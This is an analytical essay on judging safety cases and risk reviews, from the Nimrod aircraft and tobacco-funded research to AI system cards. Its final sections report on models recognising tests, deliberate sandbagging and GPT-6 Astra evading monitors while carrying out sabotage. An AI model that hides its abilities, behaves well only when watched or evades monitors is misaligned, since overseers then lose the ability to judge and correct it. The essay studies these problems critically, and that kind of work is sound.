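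Even diligent work could miss the danger, because several common practices answered the wrong question.

| Practice | What it could establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Searching decades-old design and compliance papers | Whether the original design met the rules of its time | Dangers that the designers had overlooked |
| Assessing an old aircraft "as designed" | Whether a new one would be safe | Wear, leaks and the effects of age |
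| Giving minor and catastrophic hazards equal attention | Whether every hazard had an entry | Which entries could destroy the aircraft |
| Auditing only the process | Whether the authors had followed procedure | Whether their argument was correct |

Haddon-Cave called the search through old papers "archaeology". Even a thorough search could easily miss H73, because the original designers had thought the hot duct acceptable. An auditor who checked only the process could also confirm that BAE Systems had produced reports and held meetings, yet miss the large gap in its analysis.

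The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Excluding them removed a valuable source of disagreement. They knew how the aircraft behaved in service, and they had a stronger personal interest in the truth than the manufacturer or the project team, because they or their colleagues would be on board.

Haddon-Cave also warned about Goal Structuring Notation, a popular way of drawing a safety case as a diagram. The top box usually contains the claim that the system is safe, and the boxes below contain narrower claims and evidence. An author who starts with the top box writes the conclusion first, though a good reviewer can use the diagram to find a weak step. Some of the diagrams he saw were yards long, and their complexity gave readers "false comfort".

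Cullen had heard many of the same complaints at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. A former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Cullen published his findings in 2001, the year BAE Systems started work on the Nimrod safety case.

### From safety cases to "Risk Cases"

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry rename safety cases "Risk Cases", as a reminder that their purpose is "managing risk, not assuming safety". An engineer writing a safety case can feel that each unresolved hazard spoils the document, whereas a risk case looks incomplete if it lists few hazards. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, had similarly advised the review that authors should argue that "the risks are controlled", and say where they still need to act, instead of arguing that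 "the system is safe".

His other recommendations dealt with who would do the work. The regulator would own a single, concise Risk Case for each type of aircraft, which would last for the aircraft's whole life. The regulator or the armed services would write it themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and maintenance staff. This would have removed the manufacturer's influence and brought in the people at Kinloss. But a regulator that helps write a risk case is less independent when it judges the result, and Haddon-Cave separately insisted that regulation should be independent throughout.

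He wanted to reform safety cases and has been emphatic that he did not want to abolish them. His first recommendation on them was that the ministry should keep the concept, and in 2017 he told nuclear engineers that safety cases were "invaluable tools in modern risk management" when people used them properly.

The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations and set up a Military Aviation Authority. But the ministry did not adopt the new name everywhere, and general MOD guidance still uses the term "Safety Case" in its instructions to project teams.

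Haddon-Cave's review was probably not written to reassure the public, since he called the military airworthiness system "not fit for purpose" and named the individuals he thought responsible. A reader might still be suspicious because the ministry under investigation had commissioned the review, housed it and lent it staff, and Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem goes beyond bad practice. She wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) to oppose adopting safety cases in American regulation. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from around the same time, she argued that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe", whether or not it is. People who set out to prove safety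 look for evidence that supports it and interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour, a tendency psychologists call *confirmation bias*.

If Leveson is right, a persuasive safety case is almost as likely for a dangerous system as for a safe one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 until somebody checks it. Her remedy is to look for ways the system could be unsafe instead. Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020) reports a slide on which she wrote that anyone using hazard analysis to prove a system safe is using it wrongly, because it can only help to find problems. In an example from her slides, an assessment team looked for ways an American missile defence system could launch a missile by accident. The team had no duty to defend the system, and it found so many ways that the military delayed deployment and testing for six months. In many of them, every component was working as intended.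 Leveson was promoting the team's method, but the delay suggests that the military took the findings seriously.

Haddon-Cave blamed the Nimrod accident on design flaws, organisational failures and one very bad safety case, and he thought a good one would have saved the aircraft. She overstates what the Nimrod case shows when she claims in her slides that the investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases.

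### How practitioners reply

Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil installations after Piper Alpha, accepts that confirmation bias is a problem. He writes that Britain and Australia rely on rigorous challenge by a regulator for this reason, and he calls the Nimrod arrangement seriously flawed. Wilkinson helped to design both countries' offshore systems, so he has a stake in their reputation, but his comparison is fair. An offshore operator had to convince a separate body that could refuse to accept its case, whereas the Nimrod project team commissioned, completed and approved the work itself.

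Kelly lists a lack of challengers among seven common traps in safety cases. He argues that a good safety case needs one person skilled at building it and another skilled at attacking its assumptions, and that the second is too often missing. Engineers can also write objections into the case as explicit counter-arguments, sometimes called *defeaters*. For instance, if a safety case includes the claim that fuel cannot reach a hot duct, a challenger might write that a tank could overflow during refuelling. The people making the case then have to answer that objection or leave it visibly unanswered.

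Leveson doubts that more review is enough, because reviewers suffer from confirmation bias too. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, she recalled asking a European regulator how he could judge companies' probability calculations if he did not understand their designs, and he had no answer. She also described an air traffic control standard that many experts on both sides of the Atlantic had produced and vetted. Her team easily found important cases that the supporting analysis had missed.

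She would rather have regulators require specific tasks, including a hazard analysis, than invite companies to choose their own argument. In the same *NYTimes* discussion, a railway engineer replied that confirmation bias affects every kind of regulation. The Nimrod safety case supports the engineer. Its authors did identify hazards, including the right one. People who assume that an aircraft is safe can fail to follow up a required analysis just as easily as they can write a one-sided argument.

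Neither side has strong evidence about which approach prevents more accidents. Leveson notes that civil aviation has an excellent record without safety cases. Wilkinson replies that major accidents are too rare, and have too many causes, to isolate the effect of one method. He cites a 2003 review of research on Britain's offshore rules, which found that writing a safety case had led some companies to examine their operations systematically for the first time. *Safety Cases* (2020), a paper by researchers who favour the method, accepts that confirmation bias is a credible risk and that supporters of safety cases still need to test how well they work.

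Independent challenge also requires enough people to do it. By Leveson's count in 2014, Britain had roughly one offshore inspector for every rig, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She thought that with so few inspectors, a safety-case system would leave American operators without adequate oversight. The Nimrod's single safety case had an independent adviser, who still didn't read the reports.

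## Seven questions that separate investigation from reassurance

From a distance, the Nimrod safety case looked like careful work. It had a list of hazards, an independent adviser and a risk rating for the fire that destroyed the aircraft, and it could have had all of these whether or not the aircraft was safe. The historical cases suggest seven questions that tell a reader more:

1. Could the charge have ended in "no"?
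2. Did the authors set the threshold first?
3. Do they resolve unknowns toward danger?
4. Do they say what would overturn their conclusion?
5. Do their doubts survive into the summary?
6. Had the authors a stake, and could outsiders check them?
7. Did corrections reach those who decide?

A good answer matters if it makes the authors less likely to report "safe" about something dangerous. No author can report "safe" for more than 100% of safe technologies, so

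likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / P("safe" | dangerous)

If an author would clear nine dangerous technologies in ten, the likelihood ratio of that author's "safe" verdict cannot exceed 1.11.

### The charge and the threshold

Authors who cannot conclude that a technology is unsafe will clear every technology, so their verdict has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and is no evidence of safety. Brookhaven's director came close to imposing that condition when he asked his committee only for arguments about safety. But authors who are free to report a danger may still hold back advice. Southwood's working party on mad cow disease had that freedom and still left out a precaution that it expected the ministry to reject.

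A sponsor can also easily fake an open charge by inviting any answer to a question that is unlikely to have an alarming one. According to Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, the tobacco company RJ Reynolds originated the 16 Cities Study of secondhand smoke exposure and kept substantial control of it. The published analysis pooled workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. A regulator considering a ban needed to know what the ban would change. Barnes and colleagues, critics of the industry, concluded from the same data that smoke-free policies would halve the total exposure of people living with smokers.

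Without a threshold, authors can choose a standard after they have seen the result, as the Brookhaven and CERN physicists could. Suppose a dangerous project has a 20% chance of meeting any one of three plausible standards, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it meets at least one is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

so the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 4.75, the open inquiry's figure, to about 2. The British crop trials complicate the rule, because they had no threshold either and the results still counted against two of the three crops.

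An author can fake a good answer here by announcing a generous threshold early. The asteroid test used for colliders might be such a threshold, because it allows any new risk that is smaller than an existing natural one. Kent objected that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

### Unknowns and doubts

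Pessimistic assumptions make it harder for a dangerous design to pass, but they also cause more false alarms. The Los Alamos physicists used them where it mattered, for the nitrogen reaction. Pessimism can be worth little where the margin is wide, as with the Brookhaven committee's black hole figure, which stayed far from the danger point even when hugely overstated. An author who wants to look cautious can exaggerate there and use best guesses where the margin is thin. Kent proposed a useful check for risk bounds, asking whether one would still go ahead if the true risk were as high as the bound allows.

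If no observation could change the authors' minds, they would have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous technology. The Los Alamos report did well here because it named the evidence it lacked. But somebody also has to act on contrary evidence when it arrives. When a cat died of a disease like BSE, ministers kept reassuring the public. The easiest way for authors to fake an answer about what would change their minds is to name evidence that nobody can collect, or that would arrive only after the disaster.

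The summary needs separate attention because it may be all that a minister or journalist reads. The 1975 reactor study had a fairly informative main report, but its summary would probably have sounded soothing whatever the team had found. Southwood's report complicates the question because it put its warning right beside its conclusion, and ministers dropped the warning anyway. Candour is easy to fake here too, since a phrase like "uncertainties remain" applies to any technology and gives the reader no information about the one being assessed.

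### Stakes, outsiders and corrections

Authors with a stake in the result are more likely to clear something dangerous, and less likely to get away with it when outsiders can check the work. Kent, who had no part in the Brookhaven collider, found an error that the collider's own reviewers had missed. Formal independence can still be worthless, as it was when QinetiQ approved the Nimrod work without reading the reports.

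Disclosing a stake can also hide how much influence the sponsor had. Sheldon Rampton, summarising research by Mi-Kyung Hong and Lisa Bero for the watchdog site PR Watch, describes a study that the tobacco industry funded to counter a 1981 Japanese finding linking passive smoking to lung cancer. The published study disclosed the funding but not that an industry scientist, consultant and law firm had made key decisions about the method. Formal control by the authors isn't a complete safeguard either. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* examines a tobacco-funded review whose conclusions about smoke changed, and rejects the defence that academic authors in such arrangements keep final approval of the text.

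The last question is whether corrections made after publication reach the people in charge. If they don't, those people will still be told that the technology is safe after the argument for its safety has collapsed. The American nuclear regulator communicated corrections well after the Lewis review, but by then Congress had already extended the industry's liability limit. An organisation can fake a correction by quietly posting a new version and leaving the old one in circulation.

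### The cases side by side

The grades below are judgments, and a few could reasonably go the other way.

| Case | "No" possible | Threshold first | Unknowns toward danger | What would overturn it | Doubts in summary | Independent or open to checks | Corrections reached deciders | Conclusion right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos report, 1946 | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear | Yes |
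| Recombinant DNA rules, 1975–78 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, for K-12 |
| Reactor study, 1975 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Late | Partly |
| Southwood report, 1989 | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| FDA crop policy, 1992 | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Yes so far, for food |
| Brookhaven review, 1999 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No sign of disaster |
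| British crop trials, 2000–03 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested |
| Nimrod safety case, 2001–05 | No | In name only | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Good answers to the seven questions do not reliably indicate a true conclusion. The FDA's policy scores almost as badly as the Nimrod safety case, yet its conclusion about the foods on sale has held up. Southwood's report scores better than either, but BSE did spread to people. The crop trials have the best answers, but nobody can compare their findings with commercial practice because British farmers never grew any of the three crops commercially.

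As the threshold column shows, none of these reviews fixed an acceptable level of risk in advance and then kept to it. The Nimrod team had risk categories, but it put the fatal hazard in "Tolerable" without assessing it properly. So these cases can show what tends to go wrong without a threshold, but not how well one works.

### What a good answer costs

A feature is strong evidence of an open inquiry only if an author set on reassurance would find it expensive to imitate. The most expensive is a record of sometimes saying "no", since that takes at least one project that somebody wanted and did not get. In the earlier example of 1,000 technologies, the open inquiry reported danger 125 times, counting its false alarms. The chance that it would clear 20 technologies in a row is

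0.875²⁰ ≈ 7%

An author who always reports "safe" is certain to produce twenty straight all-clears, so that run is about 14 times as likely from that author as from the open inquiry. A single "no" rules that author out. The reader should still check what was at stake, because an organisation might reject a minor project to make its approval of a major one look earned. The wording of a charge is easy to get right, so a reader should give it little weight without a record of verdicts to support it.

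A threshold set in advance ranks next, provided that it is public, dated and strict. It is informative because it has little effect on the project if the technology is safe but may end the project if it isn't. Outside checking is almost as hard to fake when the outsiders can see the data and publish what they find, but it ranks lower because the organisation often chooses them. Sending corrections to decision-makers is embarrassing and easy for others to verify, but it can only happen after somebody has found an error.

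The other three are easier to satisfy. An author who says what would overturn the conclusion takes some risk if other people can check. Pessimistic assumptions don't threaten the conclusion when the margin is wide, and stating doubts in the summary takes only a paragraph. But that paragraph can be damaging if it is specific. A sentence at the top of the Nimrod safety case stating that 40% of the hazards were still open would have hurt BAE Systems considerably.

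### What researchers have measured

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 39 that found passive smoking harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. After adjusting for each review's quality, peer-review status, topic and year, an industry tie was the only factor that predicted this conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

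Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an author without ties had a 10% chance of finding passive smoking harmless, an odds ratio of 88.4 would raise that to about 91% for an author with ties. Passive smoking does cause harm. *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke* (Flor, Anderson and Ahmad, 2024) concluded this again, although it rated the evidence for several diseases as weak. The likelihood ratio of an affiliated author's "harmless" could then be no more than about 1.1, or about 1.5 at the bottom of the odds ratio's confidence interval.

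The tobacco industry may have corrupted its authors or recruited people who already doubted the danger. Either way, readers need to be equally skeptical of their conclusions. But this was an extreme case, and ten of the mistaken reviews came from authors with no known ties to the industry.

The pattern is weaker for engineered crops. *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes* (Diels, Cunha and colleagues, 2011) examined 94 papers on health risks or nutrition. All 41 papers with an author employed by or tied to industry were favourable to the product, compared with 39 of the other 53. Funding made no detectable difference, but this is very weak evidence because only six papers had an identifiable financial conflict, and 49 declared no funding source, including 36 with an industry author. "Unfavourable" results included disappointing nutrition as well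 as health risks.

A larger study suggests how an interest can work through the choice of question. Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016), in *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, looked at crops that make their own insecticide and could classify 579 papers. Results were favourable in 54% of papers with company ties and 36% of those without. Part of the gap arose because papers with company ties more often asked whether the crops killed pests than whether pests would become resistant, and the first question usually has the more flattering answer. The rest appeared within each topic:

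- On killing pests, 69% of papers with ties were favourable, against 54% without.
- On resistance, 38% were favourable with ties, against 28% without.

Company-linked authors still reported unfavourable results in 17% of their papers, so their reports were useful. Guillemaud and colleagues also warn that favourable results may lead to company authorship rather than result from it, for example if academics invite company scientists to sign a paper once the results look good. And they measured whether the crops worked, not whether they were safe.

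Medicine has the most data. Bero also co-wrote Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers. It found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.34 times as likely as other studies to reach a favourable conclusion. Their conclusions were also only 0.83 times as likely to agree with their results, which supports reading past the summary. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference, and sponsored studies did better on blinding, the practice of hiding who received which treatment. The search for papers ended in 2015, and Cochrane rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

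Psychology offers the best evidence on commitments made in advance. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) explain that, for a *Registered Report*, a journal reviews a proposal and agrees to publish the study before the researchers carry it out. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary papers. The researchers reported that the data confirmed their first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

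If both groups tested equally good ideas and the Registered Reports were always right, 44 out of 100 hypotheses would be true. Ordinary papers would confirm all 44 true ones and 93% of the false ones (52 of 56), so the likelihood ratio of a published confirmation would be only about 1.08.

The assumption that the ideas are equally good is doubtful, because researchers may choose the new format for hypotheses they already distrust. A newer comparison, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023), partly addresses this by pairing each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. On average, the data at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in Registered Reports and 78% of those in ordinary papers. The same calculation gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.7,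 which is better but still low.

O'Mahony also notes that researchers who merely publish a plan in advance often deviate from it, because usually nobody holds them to it. A developer's safety threshold probably has the same weakness if the developer alone decides whether a model has crossed it.

### Motive, safe technologies and hindsight

Some readers will object that judging a document by its author's motive is a fallacy. In *Much of what we've been told about secondhand smoke is wrong* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2024), a researcher who helped write a disputed paper on passive smoking in the medical journal BMJ complains that opponents called the researchers agents of the tobacco industry. The journal's editors observed that the critics generally did not refer to the paper's data. If so, the critics had given readers no reason to think the analysis was mistaken.

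Motive still affects how much a reader should trust a verdict they cannot check. Barnes and Bero found that authors' interests predicted conclusions even after allowing for the usual measures of quality, and so did Cochrane, so checking those measures alone is not enough. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) sensibly argues that decision-makers should filter out attacks on a warner's character unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. Most of the seven questions don't require guessing at motive, since a reader can look for a dated threshold or a missing caveat without knowing who paid for the document.

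A second objection is that safe technologies also produce reassuring reports, and most such reports are probably true. The 41 favourable crop papers in Diels's sample, for example, could all have been correct. A reader who finds that the process was closed should therefore ignore the verdict, but not conclude that the technology is dangerous. That leaves the reader with their initial estimate of the risk, which for many products is low enough to accept.

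The charge of hindsight is harder to answer. Anyone who knows that XV230 exploded will easily find faults in its paperwork that would look trivial in the file of an aircraft that is still flying. These cases are also famous because something went wrong or people argued about them, and historians seldom study competent reviews that caused no controversy. And because the questions were drawn from these cases, we can't use the same cases to test them.

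The measured studies help because researchers chose their papers by systematic search or random sampling, and Barnes and Bero's quality assessors did not know who had written each review. These studies support the questions about the charge, advance commitments, the summary and the authors' stake. The questions about unknowns, evidence that would overturn the conclusion, and corrections rest mainly on the historical cases. A fair test would have readers answer the seven questions for a random sample of old risk reviews with the outcomes removed. Someone else would then check whether the answers predicted which reviews had missed a danger.

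### How low the bar should be for a warning

A reader who has discounted a reassuring document still has to decide what to do. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency rooms already follow this principle, accepting many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts, by contrast, tolerate some missed convictions to avoid punishing the innocent.

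His main historical example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in its booster rockets, had argued the day before that it was too cold to launch. Thiokol's managers first agreed, then overruled them after NASA officials objected. NASA's management told the inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, but engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

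The principle can be written as a simple rule. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than

C / L

Suppose a technology might cause $100 billion in damage. An investigation that costs $10 million and would reliably prevent the damage is worth paying for if the chance of damage is above 1 in 10,000. A ban that costs $10 billion is worth it only if the chance is above 1 in 10.

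The obvious objection, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", is that this would justify any scare, because someone can always describe a disaster large enough to lower the bar almost to zero. Price grants that the objection is reasonable and replies that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. He adds that the objection has little force for advanced AI, the subject of his paper, because many leading researchers in the field think the chance of disaster is far from tiny. That is a fair answer when the relevant experts are worried, but it doesn't settle whom to believe when experts disagree.

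The likelihood ratio helps with that, because a low bar does not make a poor warning more informative. If a reader initially puts a danger at 1 in 100,000, a report of danger from the open inquiry in the earlier example raises the estimate to about 16 in 100,000, enough to justify the $10 million investigation. A warning from the author who leans toward danger raises it only to about 1.2 in 100,000, which is not enough.

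It also helps to start with a limited response, such as more research. Kent addressed the complaint that strict limits on catastrophic risk would make progress impossible. He replied that more theoretical research, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have tightened the bounds a great deal before Brookhaven's full run. The same approach suited Séralini's rat study, which was reason enough for the European Union to pay for a larger study but a weak basis for Kenya's import ban.

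## System cards for frontier AI models

AI developers have to judge new dangers several times a year, because each new model may have abilities that the last one lacked. They publish their judgment in a system card, which can run to more than 100 pages.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers a typical range of subjects. Anthropic tested whether the model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, break into computer systems, or speed up the company's own AI research. It also measured how often the model refused harmful requests and how well it resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material it was working on. The card also assesses *misalignment*, which is behaviour or goals that the developer did not intend. For the most serious dangers, Anthropic compares its results with thresholds it wrote itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a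 similar Preparedness Framework, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels".

The developer's staff write most of a system card, though outside testers may contribute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, supplied an assessment for the Claude Mythos 5.2 card (METR, 2026). METR took no payment and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version.

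Cards usually appear on the day of release. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra when it released the model on 3 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on 9 November, the same day as METR's summary from the card. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply for Mythos. Google followed a different order. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 30 September that the model was "rolling out soon", and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's safety work on 13 October.

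Outsiders therefore tend to see the full argument only after the developer has decided to release the model. Kent could object to Brookhaven's reasoning before the collider reached full energy, but a critic of a system card is usually asking for changes to a product already in use. There is also a selection effect if developers publish cards only for models they release, because every card will then accompany a decision to release.

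One partial exception is Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, which describes a model that the company offered only to a limited set of partners.

### From a test score to a release

A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a particular disaster, or that the model might be able to but safeguards will prevent it. A low test score supports the first claim only if the test resembles the real danger, the testers drew out the model's best performance, and the score is below the level that would indicate danger.

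Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in June 2025 that companies rarely explained why their results implied safety. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI thought the other test was becoming too easy to be useful. The company judged its models to be "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why such scores meant the models had not yet reached that point. Google shared the results of six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores.

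Stein-Perlman also thought that companies were underestimating their models by testing them badly. Google first scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, but the score rose to about 0.72 when Google recalculated it to allow several attempts. Real users can usually try again, so the higher figure is probably more realistic.

One reader replied that high thresholds might be reasonable, because short tests do not measure the memory and sustained work that a real project needs. A high score might therefore not be alarming, but the developer would still have to make that argument in the card and show how it knows that the model lacks those other abilities.

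Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight companies and found that most of the biology tests in their latest cards were publicly described benchmarks. Models quickly reached the top scores on these, and it was uncertain what that meant for the risk. Once a model reaches the top score, a test can no longer put an upper limit on its ability. METR (2026) had the same problem with software in June 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks and found that they were not hard enough to establish a limit. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the existing trend and partly because of information from Anthropic.

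STREAM, a reporting standard from August 2025, lists what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests, including how a test relates to the threat, how the testers tried to get good performance from the model, and how people did on the same tasks. That October, a comparison of published system cards with STREAM applied Stein-Perlman's kind of criticism item by item. Such a comparison can grade only disclosure, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a poor test and lose marks for keeping a good test secret to prevent attackers from learning from it.

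### Biology from threat to decision

The biological threat that most worries developers is that a model could supply expertise an attacker lacks. Anthropic now divides this threat into two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it can give significant help with existing weapons, and CB-2 if it can do so with novel ones.

Anthropic first strengthened its safeguards over biological risks in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold at the time covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic later explained that it had not shown that the model crossed this threshold, but that improving scores meant it "could no longer confidently rule out" the danger. This conservative assumption had a downside, because the safeguards could also block harmless work. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. A company determined to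 find its models harmless would be unlikely to make either decision, though both companies still released the products.

For the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams use the model on two research scenarios. One was about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other about rare earths. Graders then scored the teams' reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card, quotes the main results:

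- In the bacteriophage scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the rare-earth scenario 14 of 16, thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5, whose card Anthropic had published seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days.
- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
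- The model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of small changes.

Fifteen eight-hour working days is 120 hours, so the model let people do the work about 7.5 times as fast. If the Opus 5.5 teams also had 16 hours, that model let them work about 4.2 times as fast. The estimated time saved was growing quickly, but the plans were still poor.

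Anthropic gave more weight to the poor plans and decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed. The decision seems reasonable, since an attacker gains little from reaching an unworkable plan sooner. But Mowshowitz wanted to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold, and doubted that this method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. If nobody has settled beforehand whether a feasibility score of 4 or 7 would count, the company can decide after seeing the score. Stein-Perlman's main complaint therefore still applied 17 months later, even though the tests had become much more realistic.

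Anthropic has also updated its policy's threshold for novel weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Such a change can correct a badly worded rule, but it makes the threshold less informative if the company already knows roughly how its next model will perform. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to decide when a model has crossed such a threshold, and separates preliminary warning signs from confirmed findings of risk.

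The safeguards, the last link in the chain, can change after the card appears. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%. It wanted to stop turning away harmless questions, and it continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology. That may well have been the right decision, but anyone relying on the safeguards as they stood when the model's card came out in June would have had an outdated picture two months later.

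### The trial with 153 novices

The figures for Mythos 5.2 depend on what participants and graders thought would have happened without the model. A randomised trial can measure that directly. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) recruited 153 novices to do biology tasks in a real laboratory, and randomly gave some access to AI models and others only the internet. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, and either group could have done better.

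About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, which suggests that the models may have helped a little.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on completing the whole set. With about 76 people in each group and 6.6% succeeding without AI, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate to roughly 22%. It is therefore good evidence against a dramatic advantage but weak evidence against a doubling of the success rate.

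The result also suggests that the precautions of 2025 may have been responses to a false alarm. It does not settle the question for current models, because the participants used models from mid-2025, more than a year older than Mythos 5.2, and because CB-2 concerns a different kind of attacker, one who needs a substitute for scarce experts.

### When the model recognises the test

Soon after Anthropic published its Claude 4 system card in May 2025, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist criticized the misalignment section on more basic grounds. The writer argued that Anthropic would have seen much the same results from a deceptive model, because such a model would behave well in tests in order to be released. The writer also suspected that Anthropic had repeatedly tested versions of the model and adjusted its training until it passed, in which case passing showed little about how it would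 behave elsewhere.

Researchers who had worked on the card disputed that account of the training. One added that they had examined many early versions, and that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up in at least one. Another said they had not meant the assessment to reassure anyone and hoped readers would decide for themselves whether to feel nervous. This researcher said Anthropic considered Opus 4 safe to release because it could not cause a catastrophe, and that this judgement did not depend on the model being well aligned. The researcher also doubted that the model could fake good behaviour without leaving signs in its written reasoning.

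*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise a test as a test. It makes a clean result less informative if the model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use. Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in 3% of the scenarios that it took for real use, but never in one that it recognised as a test. If it takes n of 100 scenarios for real use, its chance of passing all 100 is

0.97ⁿ

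A safe model would always pass, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 1 divided by that chance.

| Scenarios recognised as tests, out of 100 | Chance that the dangerous model passes them all | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 21 |
| 43 | 18% | 5.7 |
| 90 | 74% | 1.4 |

Adding more tests would help only if the model took some of them for real use.

The 43 in the middle row is taken from Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines these results. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts the score was at least 6, meaning that signs of test awareness were connected to a specific choice the model made. The figure was 36%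 for Opus 5.5 and 32% for the earlier Opus 5.

The 43% is not exactly the share of tests that the model recognised, because lower scores include cases where the model was aware of the test but this had no visible effect. It also doesn't show which way the model's behaviour changed. A model might behave better because it recognises a test, or it might treat an artificial scenario as a game and behave worse. As cheema complained, Anthropic offered little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so a reader cannot tell how far to discount the results.

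A model could also do badly in a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This matters for biology, where a low score is supposed to be reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. It was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before answering.

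These findings weaken the defence that the Claude 4 researcher offered a year earlier, at least for a model as capable as Astra. They show that Astra could evade its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, not that it was inclined to. In other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules, but evaluation awareness makes those results in particular harder to trust.

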